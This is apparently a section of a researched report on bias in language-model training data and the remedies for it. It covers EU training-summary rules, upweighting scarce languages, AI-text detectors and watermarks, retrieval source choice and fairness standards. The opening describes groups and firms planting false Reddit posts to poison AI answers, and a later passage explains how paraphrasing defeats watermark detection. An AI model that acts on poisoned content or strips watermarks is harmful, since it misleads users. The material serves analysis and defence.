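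Other people plant false posts to protest against AI companies that collect their writing. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community about this that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The false posts imitate first-person accounts, the kind of writing that makes Reddit valuable to AI companies.

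How often commercial posts succeed is unknown. The companies that sell the service have the best data, but they also have a reason to publish only their successes. Any success may also be short-lived, since ChatGPT's citations of Reddit reportedly fell steeply within weeks in August 2026. An independent test would have to compare answers to the same questions with and without the planted posts.

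## Which remedies reduce these biases, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias at every stage, from when they choose the training text to when the model searches the web for an answer. Changes to the training text are the hardest to evaluate, because a fair test requires training a second model that differs only in its text.

### Documenting the corpus

Publishing a corpus lets outsiders find faults the developer missed, though it doesn't change the model trained on it. Researchers could show how C4's list of forbidden words affected text in African American English because they could rebuild the corpus without the list. However, an open corpus can contain only text its makers can legally give away, which excludes most licensed posts and news archives.

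Written descriptions reveal less, and many developers don't provide them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites research finding that only 44.2% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, the usual page describing a model.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must put in the summaries that EU law requires. Developers choose one of three broad size ranges for their text, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens. They name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For synthetic data,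 developers name the models that generated it if those models are on the market, and describe any others.

The Commission hopes these summaries will help other companies judge how diverse the data is, but the template leaves out much of what they would need. It doesn't require the exact mix of sources or the rules for deciding which pages were good enough. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws leave the practices, standards and reasoning behind a dataset hidden. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who takes pages from it doesn't have to list the domains they came from. Pages that an assistant retrieves while answering are also exempt, unless the model is trained on them.

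The rule on domains is also unclear. The template specifies names in the form "example.com", but the accompanying notice describes a list in "summarised narrative form". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers couldn't tell whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all content combined.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a company may reveal. It names Common Crawl but not which snapshots. It fills the template's section for domains with only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", so a reader can't tell whether Reddit was among them. It is more specific about synthetic data, listing GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models as sources, but it doesn't give the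 amount of text they produced.

The prospect of enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to assess, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to impose fines. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, found that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

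| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These grades measure how well each document answers the template's questions, not the quality of the training text. Some developers also have less to disclose. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned high grades partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template has few questions about such data.

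The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Accountability Lab says the office is also investigating the public summaries. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

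California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires only high-level summaries. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to block its enforcement against the company, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### Giving scarce text more weight

A developer who knows what a corpus lacks can train on the scarce text more often. A common formula gives each language the share

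pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α,

where pᵢ is the language's share of the corpus and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the shares stay as they are, and at α = 0 every language gets the same share.

Suppose a corpus has 99 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Irish, and a model trains on 100 billion tokens. With α = 0.3, Irish makes up 20% of the training instead of 1%. English gets 80 billion tokens instead of 99 billion, and the model goes through the Irish text 20 times.

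Repeated text loses its value after a while. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. According to the formula they fitted, E passes are worth about

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/15.4))

times as much as the first pass.

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of new text |
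|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

The 20 passes over the Irish text would therefore help about as much as 12 billion tokens of new Irish text, and further repetition could not raise this above about 16 billion. The formula comes from English text, so the numbers could differ when a model trains on a small language alongside a large one. Repetition can also do damage. Proskurina and colleagues' control model lost general knowledge while training repeatedly on the same human-written biographies.

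Rebalancing groups or viewpoints is harder than rebalancing languages because a program first has to label the text. Ceron and colleagues counted 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's main corpus. A developer could try to balance them by using the right-leaning documents 1.77 times as often, but the labelling models missed a larger share of left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones. If they missed web documents at the same rates, the true ratio would be about 2.25, before accounting for neutral pages mislabelled as left- or right-leaning.

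Giving more weight to texts in a dialect can also give more weight to imitations of it. Many of the C4 texts with features of African American English are probably not by native speakers, so repeating them would repeat advertisements that imitate the dialect. Paying people to write the missing text would avoid this but is expensive, as Kamath and colleagues found with image captions.

### Removing machine-generated text

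An AI-text detector with a false-positive rate of 1% removes 10 million of every billion human-written pages. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much machine-generated text the detector catches.

Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, 24% of them machine-generated, close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the whole web. A detector that catches 72% of the machine-generated pages removes 173 million of them, along with 7.6 million human-written ones. The machine-generated share falls to 8%. If the detector catches only 36%, as the open version of Pangram did in a test on languages other than English, the share falls only to 17%, and the detector still removes 7.6 million human-written pages.

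Detectors also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. Visokay and colleagues' main detector, for example, made far more on pages that mixed English with another language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as machine-generated, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. Detectors have improved since, but a low average error rate can still hide a high rate for a small group.

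Watermark detection makes far fewer mistakes, but it only works if the company that runs the model cooperates. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues use each word to randomly divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then make the model slightly more likely to pick a green word next. A detector that has the rule counts the green words. A person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector flags texts with 129 or more, it will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts, or roughly 30,000 of a billion human pages instead of 10 million.

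A watermarked text with 150 "green" words, which the watermark makes the model favor, is easy to detect. But if someone rewrites it and removes half of the excess over chance, about 125 green words remain and the detector misses it. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out the watermark. EU law now requires companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Pages published before then will mostly stay unmarked.

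Archives from before ChatGPT's release need little checking for AI-generated text, though they contain older machine translations. They have the same skews towards English and towards the people who write most. They also don't cover later events, so developers can use them as a stable base but not as a replacement for new pages.

### When cleaning is enough in theory

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) proves when a model can cope with its own output returning as training data. The paper treats learning as a game between a generator and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid sentences, from a known collection. In each round, the opponent shows the generator a valid sentence, and the generator replies with a sentence of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some round onwards, all its sentences are valid and new. In the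 replay version, the opponent may also show the generator any sentence the generator produced earlier, including invalid ones.

The answer depends on how strong a guarantee the generator must meet and how many languages the collection contains. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. In the table, "no" means that for at least one such collection, the generator can meet the guarantee without replay but not with it.

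| The generator must succeed | Finite collection | Countable collection | Any collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed number of different examples, the same for every language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a number of different examples that depends on the language | Yes | No | No |
| Eventually, with no limit set in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eventually, but by producing a whole model instead of single sentences | No | No | No |

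Cleaning here means ignoring every sentence the generator has produced before. That alone isn't enough, because the opponent could show one real example followed only by replays, leaving the generator almost nothing to learn from. For the guarantee in the first row, Racca and colleagues have the generator repeat the first example until it has seen enough different ones, so that any replay is a sentence known to be valid. For countable collections in the third row, the generator ignores replays and also avoids producing the sentences that distinguish one language from another, so any such sentence that appears must be genuine.

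A simple case shows why the second guarantee can fail. Let the sentences be whole numbers. Language A contains all positive numbers, and language B contains 1, 2, 3, zero and all negative numbers. Suppose the generator is guaranteed to succeed on A after three examples, and the opponent shows it 1, 2 and 3. It must now produce a new positive number, such as 4. The opponent then shows it the 4, it produces 5, and so on. But the language could also be B, with the 4 and the 5 as replayed mistakes. Once enough different numbers have appeared, the generator's guarantee for B applies too, so it must produce a new number that belongs to both languages. It can't, because the only numbers in both are 1, 2 and 3, which it has already seen.

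The positive results assume that the generator can recognise exact copies of its own output, roughly as a perfect watermark would allow. But people edit and paraphrase machine-generated text on the web, and much of it comes from other companies' models. The negative results describe worst cases, in which text is chosen specifically to defeat the model, and nobody chooses web pages that way. Racca and colleagues acknowledge both points.

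A more important limit for bias is that a generator only has to produce valid, new sentences to succeed, so it could succeed without ever producing one in a minority dialect. Racca and colleagues note that restricting what the generator produces may conflict with keeping its output varied, and they leave open how replay affects variety.

### Correcting answers after pretraining

Post-training is much cheaper than building a new corpus, and it works well on the behaviour it targets. When prompts asked for respectful answers, OpenAI's InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, according to Ouyang and colleagues. But InstructGPT did not do significantly better on two tests of social stereotypes, one of which measures whether a model links pronouns to occupations. Post-training also lowered its scores on some translation and reading tests, though OpenAI reduced this loss by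 mixing pretraining text into the post-training.

Models can stop stating a prejudice and still act on it, as those in Hofmann and colleagues' study did when only a speaker's dialect indicated race. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which people quickly pair groups with words. They tested eight post-trained models and found stereotyped pairings for race, gender, religion and health, such as men with science. The models had to choose one group for each word, so a weak association could look like a strong one. But a weak association could still matter when a model ranks job applicants, because ranking also forces a choice.

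Indirect tests can reveal less bias than direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu's card game showed far less effect from false training documents than direct questions did. A developer therefore can't rely on either kind of test alone and has to test the task people will use the model for.

Remedies can overcorrect, as in the post-trained version of OLMo that over-represented women in most occupations. Post-training can also narrow the range of opinions a model expresses.

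### Choosing what an assistant reads

A company can change which pages its assistant retrieves without retraining the model. The simplest way is to block known propaganda sites, but some chatbots that stopped citing the Pravda network cited other propaganda sites instead.

A list of approved sources excludes far more. Allowing only the 100 sites that Google's AI Overviews cited most would have removed 43% of the citations in Xu and colleagues' audit, including many to small sites with specialist knowledge. If no approved source covered a subject, the assistant would have to report that it found nothing. This is better than repeating a planted story, but it leaves questions about niche subjects, such as an unusual washing machine, unanswered.

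Limiting how many pages come from the same owner is a milder remedy. Suppose a search returns ten pages, five of them from different sites in one propaganda network. If the system keeps only one page per owner, the network supplies one of six pages instead of five of ten. This requires knowing who owns each site, which propaganda networks try to hide. It also doesn't help when separate publishers copy the same story.

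Visible citations let readers judge the sources themselves, but hardly anyone clicks on them. A label beside the link, such as "Russian state media", would reach readers who never click. The assistants that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested rarely gave that information.

Somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and every candidate has its own interests or limits. Ratings firms such as NewsGuard sell their judgments. Government sanctions lists can be challenged in court, but they cover few sites, and a government could use one against its critics. AI companies have commercial ties to publishers, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions partnerships that may include the right to show partners' content to users. The EU template exempts retrieved pages, so companies don't have to explain in it how they choose which of those pages to trust. Letting users choose their own sources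 would avoid giving one company the power to decide, but many people would probably pick sources they already agree with.

### What counts as a repair?

A change that removes a bias by one standard can create one by another. In the invented corpus from earlier, 900 of 1,000 sentences about nurses continue with "she". A developer would give each sentence with "he" 1.25 times its normal weight to match the American nursing workforce, which is 87.8% female, or 9 times its normal weight to get an even split. Neither change helps when a model calls a particular male nurse "she" after the user has said he is a man.

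One position is that a model should mirror a population's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues used this standard when they compared models' answers with those of Americans. This spares the developer from deciding which opinions are right, but the developer still has to choose the population, and a company with users in India and Brazil has no obvious reason to pick Americans. Mirroring also reproduces errors. If 15% of a population believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a model that mirrors it faithfully will give that answer 15% of the time.

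A second position is that answers should follow the evidence, whatever most people believe. This is the natural standard for the vaccine question, and it favours reliable sources over balanced ones. It works less well where little research exists, as is often true of groups already poorly covered on the web. Evidence can show how many people a migration policy would affect, but it can't settle questions of value, such as whether the policy is fair.

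A third position is that models should follow an agreed norm, such as judging applicants without regard to sex. *FinGPT* takes this view of hiring. One advantage of a written norm is that people can read it and object to it. But agreement is hard to reach because people's preferences vary widely, as a survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed. In practice, the developer usually writes the norm. A norm can also conflict with the facts, as Wang, Phan and colleagues found with tests that treat all groups alike.

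These positions conflict less when the question is precise. An answer about the share of nurses who are women should match the evidence, an answer about what Americans think of male nurses should reflect the population's views, and a decision about whether to interview a particular man should follow norms. Bhargava and colleagues tested how well models distinguish such questions. But many requests don't specify a standard. Someone who asks for a story about a nurse hasn't said whether the character should be typical, so the developer's choice of default will determine what millions of readers see.
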